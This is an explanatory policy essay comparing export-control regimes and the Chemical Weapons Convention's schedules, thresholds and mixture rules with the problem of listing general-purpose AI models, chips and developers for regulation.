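# Export and chemical control lists as models for regulating general-purpose AI

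## What control lists are and why general-purpose AI is a hard case

A control list is an official list of goods, software and technology that nobody may export without a government's permission. Export control systems cover both weapons and commercial products that could also help somebody make or use weapons. Trade officials call these products dual-use items, which SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, defines as goods, software and technology with potential uses in both civilian and military products.

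Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, traces the idea of control lists back through the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who divided goods into those useful only in war, those of no use in war, and those useful in both war and peace. In 1909 the Declaration of London turned his three groups into three lists. It also let each state move goods onto a stricter list without anyone's approval, and during the First World War states did so until practically all trade was contraband. This failure is relevant to general-purpose AI, which is useful for nearly everything.

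### The path of a controlled item

According to Evans, a modern control system assumes that a state can define the items it wants to control, knows which recipients to keep them from, and can stop those recipients from getting them. The list defines the items, the licensing office judges the recipients, and customs officers and inspectors enforce the controls.

Suppose a firm that makes infrared cameras has found a buyer abroad. The relevant entry on the EU's control list describes imaging cameras built around a particular kind of heat-sensing array that responds to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres. The firm has to classify its camera, which means deciding whether it matches that description. Evans stresses this gap between the words on a list and the objects they describe. The exporter has to connect the two first, then a licensing officer, and finally a customs official with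 the crate in front of them.

If the camera matches, the next step is the end-use check, which covers who will receive it and what for. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, shows the kind of information governments require. Some of the chemicals it covers have large commercial markets, and a member state may sell these even to a country outside the treaty. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, by Rautenbach and Kumar, explains that the seller must first obtain a certificate from the receiving state. The certificate lists the types and quantities of the chemicals, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. It also commits the recipient to use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and not to resell them abroad.

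The licensing authority uses these answers to decide whether to grant a licence, and it usually does. Evans thinks "trade enabler" describes the system better than "control", because without licensing there would be no trade in sensitive goods at all. The last step is inspection, in which customs officers compare shipments with licences. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors also visit chemical plants and military sites.

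### Three regimes

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most legal force of the international arrangements relevant here. The Conference on Disarmament adopted the text in Geneva on 3 September 1992 (OPCW 2018), and the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997. It now has 193 member states. According to the Arms Control Association, Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Members must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they hold. They must also pass national laws, with criminal penalties, that extend the ban to companies and individuals.

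The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the treaty. A conference of all members and a 41-seat Executive Council make its policy, and a Technical Secretariat carries out inspections. The treaty's lists, called schedules, name the chemicals that members must declare, but the ban covers any toxic chemical held for a prohibited purpose, listed or not. The definitions in Article II are correspondingly broad. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill people or animals, injure them permanently or disable them temporarily by interfering with the processes that keep them alive. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical, by any method.

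The Australia Group is not based on a treaty. In early 1984, United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and had bought at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several governments responded with export controls, but these differed from country to country, and attempts to evade them soon followed. Australia therefore proposed that the governments meet to compare their controls, and 15 countries and the European Commission did so in Brussels in June 1985, according to the group's *About us* page. The group now has 42 countries plus the European Union, and its lists also cover biological agents and production equipment.

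Participants in the Australia Group accept no legally binding obligations. The group's results depend on what each participant does at home, and the chair's statement from the Australia Group (2026) plenary repeats that every participant keeps sovereign control over its licensing. Even so, many countries outside the group use its lists, and in 2025 Albania and Montenegro formally declared that they would adhere to its standards without being members. Participants also discussed AI at the 2026 plenary, noting "both its benefits and risks", but the chair's statement announced no control on it.

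The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and the widest range of dual-use goods, from machine tools to lasers. It replaced CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies kept advanced products from communist states during the Cold War. Seven states set up CoCom in 1950. It worked out of the US embassy in Paris and never published its lists. It was a much stronger body than Wassenaar and could block a member's exports. Evans notes that France, for example, needed CoCom's approval to sell a controlled computer to China.

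With the Cold War over, CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia, according to the arrangement's *About Us* page. It now has 42 members, and China is not among them. Members report certain transfers and refusals to each other every six months, and they make all decisions by consensus and in confidence. Each state decides for itself whether to grant a licence, so members can no longer veto each other's exports as they could under CoCom. The arrangement's stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and related goods, and it does not target any particular country.

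Evans also points out that the controls differ in economic impact. Controls on goods for weapons of mass destruction cost most economies very little, because few firms export such goods and the quantities are small. Wassenaar's entries can affect a significant share of a country's exports, so its members have more to lose from each one. In economic terms, general-purpose AI looks much more like the goods Wassenaar covers than those the Australia Group covers, even when the concern is chemical weapons.

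### From an agreed list to national law

Neither informal group can make a company apply for a licence. Members agree on a text, and each state then has to enact it. Evans reports that states copy the wording almost verbatim, on the general understanding that a state may add items to the agreed list but not remove any. The Convention's members have less freedom because the treaty obliges them to legislate.

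The EU's common control list is Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so national parliaments don't have to pass the list themselves. An earlier edition of the annex, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020), lists as its sources the Australia Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and two further regimes for missiles and nuclear goods. To keep up with these regimes, the Commission amended the list seven times between September 2021 and December 2025. It does so by delegated act, a fast form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months.

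The EU has recently done more than copy the international regimes' lists. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* notes that the November 2025 update also covers risks that EU member states agreed to address but on which the regimes could not reach unanimity. Wassenaar requires consensus among 42 governments, which is hard to get when Russia and Ukraine are both members, and an AI control that had to pass through it would face the same obstacle.

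The United Kingdom kept the EU's list in its own law when it left the Union, and now amends that copy independently. The United States writes the regimes' entries into its Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and adds entries that no regime has agreed. The numbering shows the lists' common origin, with drones listed as item 9.A.12 at Wassenaar and as 9A012 on the EU, UK and US lists. The copies can still differ from the original. In Russian translation, the drone entry would have covered model aircraft too, so Wassenaar's members added a note to exempt them. When Evans wrote in 2014, the EU's list did not have the note.

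### What a general-purpose AI model is

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many kinds of task, including tasks its developer did not plan for. The same model can draft a contract, find the bug in a program and explain a chemical reaction. It gets these abilities from training, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well and, in later stages, gives answers that its developers rate as good. The working model consists of the weights and the architecture, which specifies how the weights are combined. Anyone who has both and enough computing power can run the model. A hundred billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

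Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and after that nobody can recall the copies. Others keep the weights in their own data centres and sell access through an online service, where customers send requests and receive only the model's answers. Export law developed to control things that move across borders, but a foreign customer of an online service can get most of the benefit of a model without the model leaving the data centre.

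Governments have not settled whether general-purpose AI is dual-use in the legal sense. *Double-edged tech*, a mid-2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, found no multilateral consensus. It noted that a US executive order (since revoked) had applied the term to general-purpose models, while the EU's AI Act did not use it. The brief also noted that Wassenaar and EU controls both exempt software that is generally available to the public. On a plain reading, this might exempt any model whose weights are open to download.

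The main practical concern in the brief is that models are effortless to copy, whereas the chips that train them are physical objects and easier to trace. This is a serious problem for Evans's assumption that a state can stop an item, but export control has faced it for some time. Wassenaar's members agreed in 2001 that a transfer of controlled technology carries the same kind of risk whatever the medium, and in 2006 they adopted guidance on controlling transfers that involve no physical shipment. General-purpose AI poses a less familiar problem for the assumption that a state can define the item.

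### Discreteness and enumerability

Items on a control list have to be discrete, meaning that an official can tell them apart and so can permit one and refuse another. They also have to be enumerable, meaning that someone can name them before a shipment arrives. For AI, the questions are therefore whether a regulator can separate a model's hazardous capabilities from the rest of the model, and whether anyone can list those capabilities in advance.

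Thiodiglycol is used in textile dyeing and is also an ingredient of mustard gas. It has a name, a structural formula and a registry number, and a laboratory can identify it from a sample. A licence to buy it does not give the buyer access to other chemicals, such as phosgene. The amount sold can be weighed, and the buyer uses it up and has to apply again the next year.

A model file is also discrete. It has a size and a checksum (a short code computed from its contents), and an official could tell it from any other file. The worry, however, is about particular things the model lets people do, such as planning a cyberattack or working out a synthesis route to a toxic agent. A developer can't remove these abilities as a separate part before release, because they draw on the same weights as legitimate work and largely on the same general skill at programming or chemistry. Listing the file by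 name would not help a regulator much either. Evans observes that lists avoid naming particular companies' products partly because a company could escape control by renaming them. Similarly, the holder of a model can change its checksum by altering a single weight.

Some AI models are easier to put on a control list. The Centre for Future Generations contrasts general-purpose systems with smaller models made for one purpose, whose capabilities are defined and limited. A model that only designs proteins is much more like a listed chemical than a general-purpose model is.

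Enumerability fails for a different reason: some of a model's capabilities are latent. Ordinary use and testing have not shown them, and they appear only when someone elicits them with better prompts, added tools, further training or more computing at run time. While the drum of thiodiglycol will be the same substance next year, users can learn to get more out of a model even if its file never changes, so a regulator who classified it correctly in January may have it wrong by June. The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar criticism of the existing dual-use bodies. It argues that their frameworks rely on identifying specific uses of a technology, and that it is difficult even to test general-purpose AI for its full range of uses.

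Either condition can fail without the other, and chemical control has had mild versions of both failures. Chemicals are discrete, but nobody can enumerate all the toxic ones, because the Convention's definition includes substances that no chemist has made yet. Mixtures have the opposite problem, since states differ over how to declare trade in them even when every ingredient is on the list. Rautenbach and Kumar give this as one reason why one country's reported exports don't match another's reported imports.

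Neither condition holds for a general-purpose model, and this weakens the remedy that chemists rely on. The Convention can cover an unlisted chemical because an inspector can still point to a particular stock and ask what it is for and whether the quantity fits that purpose. A developer asked the same about a model could truthfully name many harmless purposes, and the quantity would be one file whatever the purpose.

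## Choosing what to control

A regulator who cannot list a model's hazardous capabilities could still try to control them indirectly, by requiring a license to make the chips, train the model, store its weights or run it for customers. The governments that founded the Australia Group faced a similar choice about what to control in the mid-1980s.

Other governments had no authority over Iraq's weapons plants, but they could regulate the companies in their own countries that sold Iraq ingredients and equipment, so they began with export controls on precursors. This plan made sense only because Iraq depended on imports, since a country with a large chemical industry could have made its own precursors.

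### Wassenaar's criteria

The states that later founded the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in 1994 on criteria for choosing which dual-use items to control, and members last amended the criteria in 2005. They appear in the arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) and remain on its *Control Lists* page, beside the lists that members amended in December 2025.

An item must first be a "major or key" element in the "indigenous development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities". Indigenous here means the buyer's own, so the test picks out things that help a country build or improve its own forces. Members then evaluate the item against four further criteria:

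- Foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the arrangement. If they can, a control mostly costs the members sales.
- Whether members can control its export effectively.
- Whether they can write a clear and objective specification of it.
- Whether another regime already controls it. Such an item should not normally go on Wassenaar's list too, unless Wassenaar's own purposes require extra coverage.

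The text gives no weights or pass marks. Evans also doubts that any specification can be objective. In his account, government experts negotiate definitions while worrying about both security and their own countries' exports, and calling the result objective is a way to end the argument.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep a shorter Sensitive List for items tied to advanced military capabilities. Its criteria exclude "general commercially applied materials or components". Most AI chips go to ordinary commercial data centres, so a strict reading of the criteria could keep them off the list.

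Governments have long disagreed about how closely an item must be linked to weapons to justify controlling it. Evans, drawing on the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, describes two positions inside CoCom. The United States, especially in 1949–58 and 1980–84, wanted to control anything that would strengthen an adversary's economy, reasoning that military power rests on economic power. European members wanted to control only technologies that made a direct and significant contribution to military capability. General-purpose AI is likely to revive this disagreement, because its value to an economy is much easier to show than its contribution to any particular weapon.

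### Tucker's test of governability

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, asked more broadly how far any kind of governance, from treaties to professional codes, could control a given technology. In *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), a book he edited on emerging biological and chemical technologies, he considered five characteristics: embodiment (whether the technology consists of hardware, information or a mixture), maturity, convergence (how many separate fields it combines), rate of advance, and international diffusion. Hardware that changes slowly and exists in few countries is the easiest to govern.

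General-purpose models are nearly the opposite of the items that suit control lists. Their weights are pure information, developers in several countries make the models, and the best ones change within months. None of Wassenaar's criteria covers the rate of advance, even though a clear specification can go out of date before the members agree on it.

A table in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*, adapted partly from Tucker, compares nuclear, biological and information technology. It lists civilian uses as limited for nuclear technology, extensive for biology and unlimited for information technology. Computers are everywhere, but the table rates their misuse as the least deadly of the three, causing loss of life only indirectly. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen would break this pattern, because it would spread like software and could cause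 the harm of a biological weapon.

### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models matter most for the foreign availability criterion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 for unrestricted download on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, compared with 158.2 for GPT-5.5, which came out three days later and is available only through OpenAI's service.

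Estimates of the lag vary. It was around three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that it has widened slightly since. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. The newsletter Interconnects objects that Epoch AI's index tests models in simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's average would still give only eight months.

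Suppose a control list entry had covered the weights of the best closed model in January 2026. If open models trailed by the average four months, anyone could have downloaded an equivalent by May. Wassenaar's plenary approves changes to its lists once a year, so the entry might well have covered a freely available model by the time it took effect.

Delay can still be useful. Evans counts delaying illegitimate programmes and making them more expensive among the ordinary reasons for export controls. A few months could let software companies fix flaws that a new model can find, if they use the time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

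### Five candidates

A government could control chips, model weights, access to a running model, the model's individual outputs, or the developer. Wassenaar's members wrote their criteria for goods, so applying them to a service or a company takes some interpretation, and several of the judgements below are debatable.

| Object | Available outside the member states? | Can states control its export? | Can they specify it clearly? | Does another regime cover it? |
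|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Partly. Few companies make the best ones, but Taiwan is not a member and China makes its own. | Fairly well. They are physical goods from a small number of sellers, though smugglers can move them. | Yes, by measured performance. | No. The chemical, nuclear and missile regimes have no entry aimed at AI chips. |
| Model weights | Yes, once open-weight models catch up, which takes some months. | Only while the developer keeps them secret. Copies are easy to make and impossible to recall. | Partly. One file is easy to identify, but the class of hazardous models is not. | No. |
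| Access to a running model | Yes. Foreign providers can run their own models or anybody's open weights. | Fairly well for closed models, because the provider handles every request and can close an account. | Partly. A provider can count requests, but the rule must still say which models it covers. | No. |
| Individual outputs | Often. Another model or a textbook may give the same answer. | Poorly. Officials cannot read every answer, so the provider's software has to judge it. | Rarely. The same passage may help a student or an attacker. | Partly. Entries for technology may cover instructions for making a listed item. |
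| The developer | Yes. Capable developers work in China and elsewhere. | Not as an export, but a state can inspect and fine companies on its territory. | Yes, for example by annual spending. | No. National lists name companies as suspect buyers, not as makers. |

Chips are the best candidate for control and the closest thing AI has to a chemical precursor. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why they have been useful to regulators. For several years, developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which takes enormous amounts of computing power and energy. A government that tracked those scarce resources could see which companies were scaling up and roughly predict how capable their next models would be.

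Developers now get much of their improvement from methods other than increasing training compute, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers, so training compute has become a worse guide to capability. This weakens chip controls less, because running a model also takes chips. The larger weakness of chip controls is that a chip keeps working for years after the sale, whereas a chemical precursor is used up. A chip can also train or run any model, while thiodiglycol can be used to make only a limited range of products, so the licensing officer learns very little from the item itself and has to rely on what the buyer says.

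Weights are the most direct object to control, since they contain what worries the regulator, and the United States wrote a list entry for them in 2025. It is hard to decide which weights to cover. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from 2024, points out that governments and AI companies used several terms for the most advanced models, and that the terms are not synonymous. Controls on access raise the same problem of definition and also depend on the weights staying closed. Once a developer publishes the weights, a customer refused by one provider can rent computers and run the model privately.

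Outputs come closest to something that export law already covers. Evans explains that the regimes define "technology" as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. A model's answer that explains how to make a listed chemical could fit this definition, just as an engineer's email could. It is less clear how much such an answer would help. Tucker's book distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and which spreads widely, from tacit knowledge, the practised skill of experienced laboratory staff, which stays concentrated in a few major centres. Tucker acknowledged that experts disagreed about how much protection this concentration gives. If the protection is strong, a single written answer matters less than a long exchange in which a model helps somebody correct their mistakes, and a rule applied to each output separately would not account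 for that.

### Regulating the developer

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Banking law already works this way, with duties that depend on the size and type of the institution. Drug law regulates each product separately, which they think suits drugs because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI system can become more dangerous after release because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards.

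Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly criticize the training-compute threshold. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes compute as relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it will get harder to count. They ask whether the total should include the computing that produced a model's synthetic training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. They also ask whether a new model below the threshold would be covered if it used a more efficient design that a covered model had invented. They accept that a legislature could answer such questions, but each has several plausible answers, and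 American states could choose different ones.

They also argue that the threshold misses capable models. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative. Yet the two models score 148.2 and 150.0 in Epoch's data. Both compute estimates are below SB 1047's threshold.

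A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for one. The same objection applies to any control list that names capabilities, because governments and the public learn much of what they know about these models from the developers' own tests. Other risks do not come from a single model. A foreign state might steal a training method. A developer might also own two models that become hazardous when combined, one that acts skilfully on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker one that has that knowledge.

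They are equally skeptical of regulating uses. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in consequential decisions such as hiring. As they read the bill, a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. Regulators can list companies like these one by one, which they cannot do with a model's capabilities. The duties could range from regular disclosure to constant inspection like that of nuclear plants. If reports were due at fixed intervals, nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

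Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to two objections. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among several companies to stay under the limit. They reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating commonly controlled companies as one, and that with so few firms involved the attempt would be obvious. The second objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They still think the leading firms would need their own rules, but they say they have no very good answer for everybody else. Given a lag of four to eight months, this leaves a large gap. A billion-dollar threshold would not cover a small group that downloads a recent model and trains it further for a harmful purpose.

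Their definition also leaves part of the specification problem unsolved. It counts only spending on models meant to "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks", so an auditor would still have to decide which projects qualify. A threshold in dollars may stay useful longer than one in operations, as they claim, but it is also a proxy, and cheaper training would weaken it.

A control regime would also have to settle what developers must do and who would enforce it. ARI, an American advocacy group, reports in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that three US states have passed laws on developers' safety frameworks. It argues that no law yet requires those frameworks to address the risks adequately, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. A proposal in Lawfare would place all frontier developers under a self-regulatory organisation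 whose rules had the force of law, overseen by a government agency. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body, or the body to stifle the industry, and the proposal relies on carefully designed governance to prevent both.

Foreign developers are harder to regulate. In a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) treats domestic regulation of AI applications as broadly feasible but sees a verification problem at the global frontier unlike any in earlier dual-use regimes. A government can demand accounts and test results from a company on its own territory, but not from a laboratory in another country. Even at home, regulating the developer would not settle which foreign customers may receive a model. A licensing officer deciding that still needs a description of the item.

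## Listing chemicals: the Convention's schedules and the Australia Group's precursors

Chemicals are among the easiest items to describe on a list, because every sample of a pure substance consists of the same molecules. The Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules, set out in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, have only 47 entries. The negotiators could keep the schedules short without making any poison legal to use in war, because the Convention's ban on chemical weapons also covers unlisted toxic chemicals.

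### Choosing a schedule

The annex's guidelines for each schedule mainly concern how toxic a chemical is, how close it is to a finished weapon, and how much of it civilian industry makes.

Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A chemical may belong there because a state has developed or used it as a weapon, or because it otherwise poses a "high risk" to the treaty. It can pose such a risk by being toxic enough to serve as a weapon, by being the precursor for the last stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical, or by closely resembling one in structure. If the structure is similar, governments need only expect similar properties, so they can list a substance that nobody has fully tested.

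Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a "significant risk" and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Eleven of its 14 entries are precursors. Schedule 3 chemicals pose a "risk", and industry may make them in large quantities. DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry, gives the example of phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and factories now use to make plastics.

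The wording on toxicity also weakens from one schedule to the next. The guideline for Schedule 1 refers to properties that "would" enable a chemical's use as a weapon, Schedule 2's to properties that "could" and Schedule 3's to properties that "might". None of the guidelines gives a lethal dose or a tonnage for deciding where a chemical belongs, and governments only have to take the criteria into account. The guidelines leave as much room for bargaining as Wassenaar's criteria do.

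However, governments make this judgement only when they write or amend the schedules. After that, a factory manager can tell whether a substance is in Schedule 2 by comparing its structure with the entries, without assessing how dangerous it is. A list of hazardous AI models would lose this advantage if developers had to assess a model's dangers to tell whether it was on the list.

### Limits, declarations and transfers

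The rules for Schedule 1 come close to a ban. The treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* allows a member state to hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Protective purposes include testing gas masks and detectors. A state may never hold more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

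A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals does so mainly at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. The state may approve one more facility to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and others to make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research or medicine. The treaty does not require laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine to declare their production.

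Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, which may not pass them on to a third state. Both governments must notify the OPCW's Technical Secretariat at least 30 days in advance. However, members may send up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a toxin from algae, for medical or diagnostic use if they give notice by the time of the transfer.

The treaty relies on reporting for Schedule 2 chemicals and sets no ceiling on their production. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a plant site must file a declaration if it produced, processed or consumed more than a threshold amount in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the next year. The declaration gives the chemical's name, structural formula and registry number, the quantities, and what the site used the chemical for. Routine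 inspections start at ten times the declaration threshold.

Schedule 3 is less demanding. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, only production makes a site declarable, so a factory that uses phosgene but doesn't produce it does not have to declare it. Producers can report their output in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

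| Schedule | Example | A site must declare above | Routine inspection above | Sale to a non-member state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | 100 g a year, or any amount made for protective purposes | The same amounts | Banned |
| 2A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, which incapacitates people | 1 kg | 10 kg | Banned, except in weak mixtures and packaged consumer goods |
| 2A, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, a nerve agent | 100 kg | 1 tonne | As above |
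| 2B, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | As above |
| 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

The ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members took effect on 29 April 2000, three years after the treaty itself. Until then, a seller needed the same kind of end-use certificate that is still required for Schedule 3 chemicals. Rautenbach and Kumar, who work at the OPCW, credit the trade rules with encouraging countries to join. Only four states remain outside the treaty, so the ban now affects few buyers.

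In addition to the reports from individual sites, each member declares its national imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals every year, country by country. Members had different ideas of what counted as an export, so in 2008 they agreed to define it, for these reports, as the physical movement of a chemical out of a state's territory, excluding transit. This definition works for chemicals because they are shipped physically, but it would not cover an AI model that a developer sent abroad over the internet.

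Members still have to turn these rules into national law, and many have not finished. As of 31 July 2025, 118 of the 193 members had laws that fully covered reporting on the production, processing and consumption of Schedule 2 chemicals, according to OPCW (2025). Another 13 had laws that partly covered it.

### Naming one substance or thousands

The simplest entries name a single chemical and give its number from the Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), an American organisation that registers chemical substances. Thiodiglycol's number is 111-48-8 in every language and under every trade name, so a seller can't avoid control by renaming it.

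Other entries describe a whole family of chemicals by its structure. The OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a guide for diplomats, uses the first entry in Schedule 1, which covers sarin, as its example. The entry describes a fixed core of atoms with two positions where the molecule can vary. Each position holds an alkyl group, a piece made only of carbon and hydrogen. One position can hold any of four named groups, and the other can hold any alkyl group with up to ten carbon atoms, in a chain or a ring.

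Every combination counts as listed unless the schedule exempts it. There are 879 open-chain groups with up to ten carbon atoms, including branched ones, so this entry covers more than 3,500 chemicals even without counting groups that contain rings. If the schedule had named only sarin and a few relatives, a weapons programme could have switched to a slightly different, unlisted molecule.

A few entries cover most of the chemicals that members report. The *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, describes an OPCW reference work whose 2024 edition contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals. Each of the 17 entries in Schedule 3 names a single substance, so nearly all of the 2,236 fall under the 30 entries in Schedules 1 and 2.

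Registry numbers work less well for families of chemicals, because a chemical can belong to a family before anyone has given it a number. The handbook uses the OPCW's own codes for chemicals without one. Whether a schedule covers a chemical depends on its structure, and the number only helps people look it up. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has advised against relying on registry numbers alone to decide what a schedule covers.

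Listing by family makes sense because chemicals with similar structures often have similar effects. AI has no equally good guide to a model's capabilities. Two models can have the same architecture and number of weights but very different capabilities because their developers trained them on different data. An entry that described only a model's structure would therefore cover harmless models along with dangerous ones.

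Even a broad family entry covers only structures that governments have thought of. Heydenrych, in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, warns that AI can help people discover classes of compounds that the Convention does not list. She also argues that AI software could help the OPCW by analysing trade data, letting it concentrate on suspicious activity and rely less on lists.

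### Mixtures

Industry sells many chemicals in mixtures, so a list has to specify how much of a controlled ingredient makes the whole product controlled. The treaty generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, unless the total weight and the ease of recovering the chemical pose a risk. It left members to agree on the figures.

Members settled on a single percentage for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3 chemicals. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000) exempt any mixture that contains 30 percent or less from declaration. This limit is easy to apply, but it does not account for the total weight of the chemical. A factory that processes 100 tonnes of a dye mixture containing 30 percent thiodiglycol has handled 30 tonnes of a mustard gas precursor and does not have to declare any of it. A factory that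 processes 3 tonnes of a 40 percent mixture has handled only 1.2 tonnes but must declare it.

States did not agree on low-concentration limits for the more dangerous Schedule 2A chemicals until 2009. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009) exempt mixtures containing 1 percent or less of these chemicals. Between 1 and 10 percent, a mixture is exempt only if the annual amount, by weight, stays below the inspection threshold.

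Putting the 2009 rule into national law has taken even longer. The United States lowered its concentration threshold to match the guideline in July 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). In its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025), the OPCW was still asking members whether they had adopted the rule and, if not, why not. Governments took twelve years to agree on a percentage for substances they had already listed, which is a discouraging precedent for AI thresholds that may need to change every year.

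The ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the Convention has its own concentration limits. An OPCW decision from 2000 exempts products that contain 1 percent or less of a Schedule 2A chemical or 10 percent or less of a 2B chemical, as well as consumer goods packaged for retail sale or individual use.

### What the Australia Group adds

The Australia Group's precursor list looks simpler than the Convention's schedules. The group's *Export Control List* (2025) gives each precursor's name, CAS number and schedule, if any. Some precursors, such as potassium fluoride, are marked "Not Listed", meaning that no schedule covers them. The group can control such chemicals more easily than the Convention can, because its list applies only to exports and places no reporting duties on factories that make or use them at home.

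The group also controls biological agents and production equipment, neither of which the schedules cover. According to a 2020 US rule on govinfo, it controls related technology as well. *Chemical Precursors and Associated Equipment, Technology and Software*, in the 2001 Foreign Policy Report, describes US controls on software and whole plants, applied in coordination with the group. These broader controls reflect the group's origin in the Iraq case, since a government that cannot import precursors may try to import a factory that makes them.

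These additions need different kinds of entry. A reaction vessel has no molecular formula or registry number, so its entry has to describe features such as its volume and the materials that touch the chemicals. Biological agents have names, but a living culture can grow, and a small sample may be all a weapons programme needs. A weight threshold like those for Schedule 2 would therefore be a poor measure of the danger. A file of model weights is similar in this respect, because it can be copied.

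### Thiodiglycol under both systems

Suppose an American company makes inks with thiodiglycol and also sells the pure chemical. Its supplier's safety sheet gives the CAS number, 111-48-8. The company can use that number to find the chemical as entry 13 in Schedule 2B and item 1 on the Australia Group's list. Classification takes a few minutes and no special expertise.

The company's obligations depend on how much of the chemical it handles. At 800 kilograms a year, the site is below the threshold and files no site declaration. At 4 tonnes it must file one, and at 12 tonnes it is also subject to routine inspection. The government must send the OPCW its report on past activity within 90 days of the end of the year, and its forecast for the next year at least 60 days before that year begins. If the company later plans extra production, the government must declare it at least five days before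 work starts.

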